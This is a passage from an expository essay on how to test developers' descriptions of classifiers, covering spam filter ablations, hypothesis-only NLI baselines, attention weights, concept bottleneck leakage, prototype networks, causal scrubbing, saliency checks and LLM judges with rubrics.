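The totals also don't show how many individual messages the filters classified differently. Cormack and Lynam compared pairs of filters on the hams that only one of the two had classified correctly. They report a p-value below .004 for the full filter against learning alone, and below .035 against rules alone. The first would fit learning alone misclassifying the same six hams as the full filter plus nine more, which gives .0039. The second would fit rules alone misclassifying 17 hams but none of those six, which gives .0347. If so, adding the learning component to the rules corrected 17 errors and introduced six, although the totals differ by only 11.

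The kinds of message each version blocked support this reading. The rules alone blocked nine personal messages, while the full filter blocked none. But the full filter also blocked three messages about transactions, such as receipts and travel bookings, and the rules alone blocked no messages of that kind, so the learning component might have made the filter worse for someone waiting for a receipt.

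The learning component's contribution also depended on how it was trained. In SpamAssassin's standard configuration, it learned from the rules' classifications without help from the user. This configuration let through 7.49 percent of spam, only two percentage points less than the rules alone. A developer who cited the 1.51 percent figure to advertise SpamAssassin's learning would have been describing its performance with an unusually diligent user.

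Jonathan Zdziarski, who wrote DSPAM, another of the filters in the test, rejected an earlier version of the study entirely in *Review of Gordon Cormack's Study of Spam Detection* (2004). His most serious objection was that SpamAssassin had produced the initial labels and the recipient had corrected only the mistakes he noticed. If a mistake went unnoticed, a filter that classified that message correctly would be scored as wrong.

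He also cited a test in which another filter's developer sorted his own mail several times and estimated that people label 99.84 percent of messages correctly. At that rate, about 14 of the 9,038 hams would have the wrong label, more than the difference of nine between the full filter and learning alone. The later paper's procedure addresses much of this problem. The recipient rechecked every message on which any filter disagreed with the label, and the researchers repeated the runs until no corrections remained. The only wrong labels left would be those that every filter agreed with and the recipient had accepted.

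Zdziarski's second main complaint was that people had written SpamAssassin's rules after seeing much of the spam of the period, whereas the other filters started with no training. He wanted rules at least eight months older than the mail. This seems a fair objection to ranking SpamAssassin above filters like his, but it matters less when comparing SpamAssassin's own parts. If the rules had an unfair advantage, they would do worse on new spam than the table shows, and the learning component would matter even more. Cormack and Lynam estimate that the share of spam that the rules alone missed rose from 7.7 to 11.4 percent over the eight months, which is consistent with the rules going out of date.

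Zdziarski was also right that one person's mail can't represent everyone's. The recipient had used the same address for 20 years, and 82 percent of his mail was spam. Zdziarski's other complaints included the age and settings of the filters and the researchers' refusal to release their test code. The researchers later published a toolkit and used the same mail in the TREC evaluations, where other groups could compare their filters on it. Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, thought the original test was correct and Zdziarski's reply contained some errors (jmason.ie, 2004). Mason and Zdziarski each had a filter in the test.

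### Classifiers that see one of two sentences

Language researchers have had a longer argument about what removing an input can prove. It concerns natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). A developer would naturally say that such a classifier compares the two sentences.

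In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premises, because it is to judge whether each hypothesis follows from its premise. On SNLI, a large collection based on photo captions, the classifier reached 67.0 percent accuracy, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it reached about 53 percent, compared with 35 percent.

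The clues came from how the collections were made. Paid workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type, and many used the same tricks. To contradict a caption, they often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write an entailed hypothesis, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral hypothesis, they often invented a purpose. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis said she was selling them to provide for her family.

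*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports the same problem in six of ten collections, where a classifier that saw only the hypothesis did significantly better than one that always chose the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that the clues remain when language models write the sentences. Classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model also did better on hypotheses from other models than on those written by people, which suggests that the models have similar writing patterns.

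Gururangan and colleagues then asked whether full classifiers, which see both sentences, use these clues. They divided the test examples into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had classified correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three full classifiers got 93.4 percent of the easy SNLI examples right but 72.7 percent of the hard ones. The researchers concluded that full classifiers rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis.

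The drop is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the hard examples may also be harder for someone who reads both sentences. By definition, the hypothesis-only classifier got none of the hard examples right, so the full classifier must have used something the simpler one did not to get 72.7 percent of them right.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested full classifiers more directly. They chose examples in which one sentence contained clues to the label, left that sentence unchanged and edited the other so that a different label became correct. For instance, one hypothesis said that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking an ox in a green field, which made the hypothesis false. In the edited premise she sat on an ox in the Sahara, which made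 it true.

A classifier that ignored the premise would have kept its original answer and got the edited example wrong. On 300 edited SNLI examples, the full classifier was right about 73 percent of the time. A simpler classifier that read both sentences as unordered words and short phrases was right on 16 percent, so the edits did more than introduce new giveaway words. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples from a related task and got similar results. They conclude that a classifier scoring well with only one sentence suggests that full classifiers might ignore the other, but doesn't prove it.

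Their evidence supports this, although they overstate how uniform it is. They describe accuracy on edited examples as consistently above 70 percent, but it was 42 percent on the 50 SNLI examples they changed from neutral to entailment. The classifier clearly used the premise, but failed to use it correctly on many of the examples chosen for their clues.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that whether a classifier uses the premise depends on the data. They replaced each premise with one chosen at random from another example, rather than editing premises by hand. The new premise was usually unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label became neutral. They counted how often the replacement changed a classifier's answer on examples it had labelled as entailment or contradiction.

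When the premise was replaced with one unrelated to the hypothesis, classifiers changed their answers at least 97 percent of the time on the RTE dataset. On MultiNLI the figure ranged from 47 to 82 percent, so even the best classifier kept its answer in almost one in five cases. Clues in the data did not reliably predict whether classifiers would keep their answers. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, classifiers that saw only the question scored well, but full classifiers changed their answers at least about 98 percent of the time when given the wrong passage.

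This does not contradict Srikanth and Rudinger, whose examples came from SNLI and an extension of it. Elazar and colleagues had left SNLI out because random swaps did not reliably produce neutral pairs there. So many SNLI captions mention a man or a woman that two unrelated captions can seem to describe the same person. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs by hand, only 70 percent were neutral.

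A classifier that changes its answer after a swap doesn't necessarily understand how the sentences are related, either. As Elazar and colleagues point out, a classifier that only checked whether the sentences shared words would do very well on their test, because randomly paired sentences share few. When they also trained one classifier on swapped pairs labelled as neutral, it changed its answers 99.7 percent of the time instead of 71.5. Its accuracy on ordinary examples stayed at 89.3 percent, so that measure didn't reveal the change. The extra training may have taught it to compare the sentences or just to notice when they share few words.

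### Why retraining answers a different question

A seemingly simpler test is to give the full classifier a hypothesis with no premise. Elazar and colleagues reject this test because a changed answer could mean either that the classifier needed the premise or that it is behaving strangely because it has never seen an example without one. Researchers call such an input off-distribution because it is unlike the data the classifier trained on.

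Covering part of a photo with a grey square removes what was under the square, but it also adds a grey square with sharp edges. If an image classifier's accuracy then drops, either change could be the cause. Spam filters mostly avoid this problem because every message already lacks most of the tokens a filter knows, so a missing token is not unusual.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) tested methods meant to show which pixels matter most to an image classifier. It used a procedure called remove and retrain, which replaces the supposedly important pixels with a constant colour in both the training and the test images, then trains a new network from scratch. Because the new network was trained on images with these patches, any loss of accuracy had to come from the missing information rather than from the unfamiliar patches.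 Several popular methods were no better at finding important pixels than choosing them at random.

In one experiment, researchers replaced 90 percent of the pixels in each image, chosen at random, and trained a new network on the altered images. It still reached about 64 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, compared with 77 percent on complete images. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information for a network trained on them to classify most images correctly. This does not mean that the original network ignored 90 percent of each image, because the 64 percent accuracy was measured on the new network.

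A classifier trained only on hypotheses is a retraining ablation too. It shows what information the hypothesis contains, and Elazar and colleagues object to using it as evidence about a full classifier for the same reason. It can still support the conclusion that a full classifier uses the premise. In Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment, the same type of network reached 91 percent accuracy on SNLI with both sentences and 70 percent with only the hypothesis. If 70 percent is close to the best possible without the premise, the full classifier must be using the premise to reach 91.

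As with the face in the interview model, a small loss shows only that a new classifier could do without the input. The old one may still have relied on it. To check a developer's claim that the current product ignores an input, the tester has to change the input and run that product. Swapping the input for a realistic alternative, as with the year or the edited premises, reduces the off-distribution problem without replacing the classifier.

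### Whether image classifiers use texture or shape

For pictures, realistic alternatives are harder to find. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 percent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22 percent for a standard convolutional network (CNN), a type of neural network widely used for images. Many researchers took this as evidence that such networks recognise objects mainly by their texture.

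A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, but not how much it relies on the other cue. If the correct shape added 10 points to a category and the correct texture added 11, the network would label a cat shape with elephant texture as an elephant every time, even though shape counts nearly as much as texture. On an ordinary photo of a cat, where both cues agree, it might recognise the animal from either. The score also leaves out answers that matched neither cue, so it doesn't measure how often the unusual pictures confused the network.

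In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues (2025) weakened shape, texture and colour separately and measured how well networks and people still recognised the pictures. They concluded that CNNs rely mostly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts of an object, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. This method comes closer to testing what a network needs when the cues agree, as they do in almost all real photos.

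Smoothing a picture to weaken its texture can also blur fine edges, and some of the drop in accuracy may occur because the smoothed picture looks unlike anything in training. The two studies also define shape and texture differently. The edge of a tuft of fur could count as either, so part of the dispute is about definitions. A developer who says that a network "recognises objects by shape" would have to specify whether "shape" means the outline of the whole animal or the edges of its ears.

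Burgert and colleagues also found that models for everyday photos depended most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A sound experiment on everyday photos would therefore be weak evidence for a developer's claim about which features medical software uses to classify scans.

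## Neural networks said to show their own reasons

Some developers try to make such experiments unnecessary by designing a neural network with a part that people can read, such as a set of weights on the words of a text. They present that part as the network's own description of its reasons for each decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about models that are interpretable by design still applies, because training determines what the readable part contains.

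### Attention weights

Many language networks contain an attention mechanism. In the classifiers that researchers have argued about most, an encoder first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its hidden state (h). The attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight (a), and the weights add up to 1. The network computes its output from the weighted average:

average = a1 × h1 + a2 × h2 + … + an × hn

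Developers often display attention weights as a heat map over the text, which implies that the darkest words decided the outcome. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this idea in *Attention is not Explanation*, using networks that classify texts, answer questions or compare sentences. One network gave a film review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative, and the darkest word on its heat map was "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network unchanged, searched for different attention weights that would give the same score, and found a set that made "was" the darkest word. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

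To see how this can happen, suppose the network turns the average into log-odds, and the hidden states of three words would each give log-odds of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7 on their own. Any weights on these three then give a score between 0.009 and 0.011. The hidden states can be this similar because the encoder reads the whole text in both directions, so the hidden state for "was" may contain information about "waste", as Jain and Wallace suspected. If they are right, a heat map shows which positions the network read after the encoder had mixed the words, though people take it to show which words mattered.

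Removing words one at a time is a more direct test. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by how much the output changed without them and compared this ranking with the attention weights. The average correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the data. A ranking by gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each word's input, agreed with attention about as poorly, at 0.08 to 0.47. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, as expected if mixing is the problem.

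Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the experiments with substitute weights. Film reviews in the data average 179 words, so someone free to choose every weight for each review can easily find another set that gives the same output, but the trained attention mechanism might never produce that set. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a heat map can be one explanation among several, and that finding another does not make it false.

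They proposed a stricter test, in which a second network must learn to make the same predictions as the first while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The second network succeeded. On film reviews, its weights differed from the first's by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original.

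However, the second network is a different model, so each heat map could be faithful to its own network. Jain and Wallace's substitute weights concern the original network, so they show that this network did not have to put its weight on "waste" to reach its answer. They do not show whether the word itself was necessary.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the weights contain useful information. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it fixed attention weights from various sources. These are its F1 scores:

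| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

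The original weights clearly pick out informative words. But as with a retraining ablation, the simple network learned to use them from scratch, so the original network may have used them differently.

Some networks hardly need attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the original type of network to weight all positions equally, its F1 score on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. A heat map of such a network's attention can't show much about how it makes decisions.

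*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites both papers as evidence that attention weights do not, in general, faithfully reflect a model's decisions. That is a reasonable summary of results from 2019, but it has exceptions. In the diabetes records, a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis, and changing the attention weights did change the output for patients the network classified as diabetic. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, so their results may not carry over to other kinds of network. Before showing customers a heat map, a developer can remove the highlighted words and see whether the output changes.

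### Concept scores that contain more than the concept

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two steps. The first part takes an image, such as a knee X-ray, and scores several named concepts, such as bone spurs. The second part uses only these scores to predict how severe the arthritis is. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and get a new prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) states that the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck".

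This is true of the design, but the prediction can still depend on more than the named concepts, because their scores can carry other information. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the first part gives bone spurs a score of 0.91 when the arthritis is severe and 0.83 when it is mild. Both scores correctly indicate that spurs are present, but the difference also gives the second part information about severity.

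*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model's concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. The researchers trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true answer to both questions was therefore always no, so the model should have been guessing, with 50 percent accuracy, but it reached 69 percent.

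The first part was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so its training did not reward encoding them in the scores. But a score for "is a 4" also reflects how far an image is from looking like a 4, and that differs between a 9 and a 0. The scores correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

The effect was larger when Mahinpei and colleagues trained both parts together on an incomplete list of concepts. They generated three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of x and y but none for z. A model using only those two signs could determine the answer when they agreed but would have to guess when they differed.

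The best possible result can be calculated as an AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Half the positive cases have both signs positive, and these outrank every negative case. The other half have mixed signs. They outrank the half of the negative cases with two negative signs and tie with the rest:

AUC = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875

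A network trained on the true signs achieved exactly this figure, while the concept model achieved 0.999. The concept model's scores for x and y also encoded information about z. Adding an unlabelled score for the missing concept did not fix this, and neither did a method that removes correlations between concepts.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same problem in medical images. They predicted arthritis grades from knee X-rays using ten concepts, first one at a time and then all together, and compared three ways of training. Joint training adjusts both parts of the model together. Sequential training finishes the first part and then trains the second on its scores. Independent training uses the true concept values for the second part. The table shows the prediction error:

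| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Prediction from the true concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with a single concept did almost as well as one with all ten, and far better than it could have done with only the true value of that concept. Its one score must have contained much more information than the concept itself. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that does what developers promise. But the independent models had slightly lower errors than the true values on six of the ten concepts. Their scores were not rounded to definite answers, so the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues described could explain some of this.

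*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tries to measure leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. The difference is 19 percentage points in the digit example. But a model can leak information and still fall short of that accuracy because it makes other mistakes. With all ten concepts, the jointly trained X-ray model had a larger error than predictions from the true concept values, so this measure would miss any leakage.

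*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well the label can be predicted from the concepts' true values and from the model's scores for them. It starts with the concepts least related to the label and adds the others one by one. This order is useful because a score for an irrelevant concept should not help predict the label. In one example, a model for recognising men encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

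Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage as information. In the example with three numbers, the sign of x carries 0.19 bits of information about the label, since it raises the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 75 percent. If the model's score for x carried 0.5 bits, the extra 0.31 would be leakage. They also measure how much extra information the scores contain about each other. Both measures predicted well how models would respond when people corrected the models' concepts.

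A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model decides from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the measures of Parisini and colleagues to four designs, using one training run of each. Leakage about the label was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a design that represents each concept by a longer list of numbers, and 0.108 for a probabilistic design. The fourth design had the best score, 0.002, because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

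The simplest remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this lowered accuracy to about 50 percent on data where the concepts gave no information about the label. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible if the developer both rounds the scores and trains the two parts independently. Rounding alone is less safe, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digits. Many such answers together can identify an image.

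Other remedies constrain training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* specifies in advance which concepts may influence which predictions. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an ad hoc version of the information bottleneck, a training approach that balances keeping information about a concept against discarding the rest.

All these remedies can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Without information about z, no model can get more than 75 percent of the three-number cases right. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete and that some leakage is therefore benign, as long as predictions still improve when people correct the concepts. He proposes training models to predict well when a user has supplied all the concepts.

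This may be good advice for building a useful model, but it doesn't make the description accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. That seems wrong if the question is why the model made a prediction, since nothing else affects the predictions of a model that uses only the listed concepts. The list is incomplete only as an explanation of the correct answer.

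The difference matters to anyone who corrects a score. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies and has a concept score for how aggressive a tumor looks. If training has hidden information about metastases in that score, a doctor who corrects the score also changes the model's information about metastases. A developer who wants to keep the leakage could describe the model as using both the named concepts and other information from the image.

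### Prototype networks

Prototype networks classify an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. The best-known, ProtoPNet, explains its identification of a bird by showing a patch of the photo next to a similar patch from a known member of the species. Its developers credited it with transparent, human-like reasoning, often summed up as "this looks like that".

The network does compute such a comparison. It first converts the image into a grid of number lists, one for each region, and measures the distance d between each list and each stored prototype. It then calculates:

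similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The highest similarity for each prototype goes into the final decision. At the end of training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest list from a real training image, so that each prototype can be shown as a picture.

The description fails if these numbers can be close for two patches that don't look alike to a person, or far apart for two that do. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found both problems. They added noise too faint for people to see, trying to make the network match a prototype, such as a bird's head, to an unrelated part of the photo, such as the stomach. This worked for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes on 99.5 percent of 200 photos with one version of the network and 93.0 percent with another.

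Ordinary photos don't contain noise designed for this purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often the explanations are wrong in normal use. The second experiment is more worrying for developers. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photos of half the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files. People barely notice the difference, and it could easily arise if the photos came from two sources.

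The three versions of the network reached 80 to 82 percent accuracy when the test photos had the same pattern of compression as the training photos, but only 45 to 50 percent when the test photos were uncompressed. Photos of the other species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the species with compressed training photos. For the first version, accuracy on that half must have fallen by about 71 points. The network had relied on compression to identify those species, while its explanations still showed patches of birds.

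Hoffmann and colleagues could reduce both problems. Training on photos with added noise cut the success rate of the first attack to 34 and 27 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on normal photos by about 20 points. Their remedy for the compression problem was to compress training photos of all species at random, which lowered accuracy much less. These networks reached 76 to 78 percent on uncompressed photos, compared with 76 to 80 percent for networks trained without compression. A developer has to know about the shortcut to apply this remedy, and the explanations did not reveal it.

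### Replacing activations to test an account of a mechanism

Researchers sometimes describe a network's whole mechanism, including which internal part computes what. Matching outputs can't confirm such an account, since they show only that it predicts the network's behaviour. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes testing the account by replacing the network's activations. If a part matters only because it detects some property, its activation on one input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input that has the same property. The tester makes all the replacements the account allows and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

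The researchers applied this to a small network that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. For example, "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- The count test: it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- The nesting test: reading from the right, there are never more opening than closing brackets.

They believed that two of the network's attention heads, which move information between positions, carried the result of the count test and that a third carried the result of the nesting test. According to this account, the network needs nothing else to reach its answer.

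Suppose the original string is "(())". The tester can take the two counting heads' activations from "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the nesting head's activation from "()))", which passes the nesting test. The rest of the network's final calculation uses activations from a random string. If the account is correct, the network should still output "balanced", even though neither "())(" nor "()))" is balanced.

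The researchers repeated this for thousands of strings and measured the loss, which is small for correct answers and very large for confident mistakes. They placed each result on a scale from 100 percent, the loss of the intact network, to 0 percent, the loss when its answers come from random strings:

| What the researchers tested | Loss | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
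| Two heads count, one checks nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but the counting heads also check that the first bracket is open | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| A fuller account that also covers how the heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Answers from random strings | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The improvement from 88 to 93 percent came from correcting an error in the first account. Strings such as ")(()" have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the counting heads treat them as unbalanced because they start with a closing bracket. The first account allowed the tester to use such a string as a donor for a balanced one, which pushed the network toward the wrong answer. The corrected account rules this out, and the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

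A reader could not easily guess from a score of 88 percent that anything was missing. An account that names a slightly wrong property can still score well if that property usually occurs with the right one. Here, most strings with equal numbers of brackets in the right places also start with an opening bracket.

The percentages also look better than they are because the bottom of the scale is so low. Only 26 percent of the strings were balanced. A program that always gave a 26 percent chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, which counts as 87 percent on this scale. The fullest account, at 72 percent, therefore did worse than such a program, as the researchers later acknowledged. They still considered the result meaningful because the network with replaced activations is very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss. Accuracy gives them some support, since the fullest account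 was right 82 percent of the time and always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 percent of the time.

A higher score can come from a worse test. When the researchers split the nesting head's input into smaller pieces and took each piece from a different string, the score rose from 77 to 84 percent. A more specific claim should be harder to satisfy, but mixing the pieces had diluted signals left out of the account. The researchers did not accept the gain as legitimate. They suggested letting an opponent choose among the permitted replacements, so that an account would be tested against the most damaging ones.

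Using activations from real strings reduces the off-distribution problem, but the network may still never produce that combination of activations by itself. Readers can judge a developer's description by how it scores against rival accounts of the same network and against a constant guess.

### Checking the inspection tools

Margeloiu and colleagues also looked for the parts of an image that influenced each concept. They used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels to which a network's output supposedly responds most. For the pattern of a bird's wing, the maps highlighted the entire bird. Either the concept or the maps could have been wrong, and the researchers acknowledged that existing methods may be unsuitable for this kind of model.

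Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and drew the map again. Plain gradients passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a method that produces sharp and convincing pictures, gave nearly the same map even with the higher layers randomized. The map mostly traced edges in the photo, which a program with no access to the network could have done.

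The three-input spam filter shows why such a method can't verify a description. A tool that highlights whichever feature of a message is most unusual would highlight the links in a message with ten links, even if the filter's weight on links were zero. Changing the weights exposes this immediately, but a person who looked only at the original filter might be satisfied, because that filter does give points for links.

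A map can pass the check by changing with the weights and still highlight the wrong things. A stronger test needs a network whose reasons are known. The tester can plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the network relies on it, and then see whether the tool finds it. The compressed bird photos allow this kind of test, because the fall in accuracy shows that the network used the compression.

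Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted words in texts so that a single word determined the label or, in a harder version, the order of two words did. They then checked whether methods for ranking words by importance ranked the planted words highest. Some popular methods did poorly even with simple shortcuts, while a gradient method that many researchers considered too crude worked very well on BERT, a widely used language network. The results also depended on the network and on each method's exact settings, so a developer should run this test on the type of classifier being described.

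Tests with planted shortcuts are unrealistic in that the tester knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that the methods they tested were ineffective when the user did not know which shortcut to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight parts of an image could also indicate a shortcut that the network did not use. A saliency map with no sign of a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses none, and a map that seems to show one is a reason to change the highlighted part of the image and run the classifier again.

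## Language models used as classifiers with written criteria

A developer can also make a classifier by writing instructions for an existing language model. To grade chatbot answers, a company can put its criteria and an answer in a prompt and ask the model for a verdict. A moderation team can do the same with its content policy. Researchers call a language model that grades text an LLM judge, and its list of criteria a rubric.

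The prompt that states the criteria also serves as the developer's description of the classifier. Unlike separate documentation, it can affect the verdicts, because the model processes it before giving each one. The size of this effect depends on the model's weights, which were usually trained before the criteria were written. A developer who says that answers pass if they are correct, complete and safe is restating the instructions, and still has to test whether the verdicts follow them.

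### Predicting the verdict from the criteria

One test asks the judge for a score on each criterion as well as an overall verdict. The tester then finds the weights that best predict the verdict from the scores:

verdict = b0 + b1 × score1 + … + bk × scorek + error

unexplained share = sum of squared errors / sum of squared distances of the verdicts from their mean

The unexplained share is 0 percent if the verdict is always the same weighted sum of the scores, and 100 percent if the scores don't help predict the verdict.

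Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, ran this test on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from a public chatbot site. The judge compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then decides which is better overall, each time on a five-step scale. The prompt forbids any other criteria. The researchers also tried a fuller formula that adds the square of each score and the product of each pair:

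| Judge | Unexplained by a weighted sum | Unexplained by the fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 48.2% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 62.4–63.1% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 89.9–93.2% | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that many popular judges do not implement their rubrics as instructed.

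### What a poor fit can mean

The regression assumes that a judge weights the criteria the same way for every question, but the prompt instructed judges to consider which criteria mattered most for each task before giving a verdict. Suppose a judge uses only correctness for mathematics questions and only style for poems, with equal numbers of each. If the two scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the regression leaves half of the variance in the verdicts unexplained, even though the judge followed the prompt.

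This defense works less well when the scores are correlated, because it then hardly matters which one the judge uses. In the example:

unexplained share = (1 − correlation) / 2

Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most criteria. At 0.93, the unexplained share in the example would be 3.5 percent. If the correlations hold between scores for individual answers, and not just between the average scores of the models that wrote the answers, changing weights can explain very little of the figures in the table.

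A judge may also combine its criteria by a rule other than a weighted sum. Suppose an answer passes only if it meets all five criteria, and it has an independent 50 percent chance of meeting each one. A weighted sum explains 16 percent of the variance in the verdicts, and the fuller formula explains 48 percent. Even though the judge applies its rule without error, the fuller formula leaves 52 percent unexplained, about as much as for QwQ-32B with reasoning.

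If the prompt states a rule for combining the criteria scores into a verdict, the tester should apply it and count how often the result differs from the judge's verdict. If the prompt leaves the weights to the judge, the developer can have the judge output them before its verdict, then check the verdict against them. Without stated weights or a stated rule, a poor fit between scores and verdicts can't refute the description, because the description doesn't specify how the criteria combine.

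In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) show how much the pass rate can depend on the rule for reaching a verdict. They applied ten yes-or-no checks to 80 responses that human annotators had found true to their sources. When one "no" was enough to fail a response, 41.2 percent passed. When the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was given the same checks as a paragraph and asked for an overall verdict, 75.0 percent passed. They infer that the judge did not fail an otherwise good response for one borderline fault. This is sensible if the developer wanted an overall assessment, but it departs from the rubric if every check was supposed to be compulsory.

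Part of the unexplained share in the 2025 study also comes from the measurement, because the program recorded "no preference" when it could not find a score in a judge's reply. This happened for 13 to 17 percent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores in the two settings without reasoning, and for a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety scores. It happened for only 1 to 5 percent of QwQ-32B's scores without reasoning, but that judge's unexplained share was still 60 percent.

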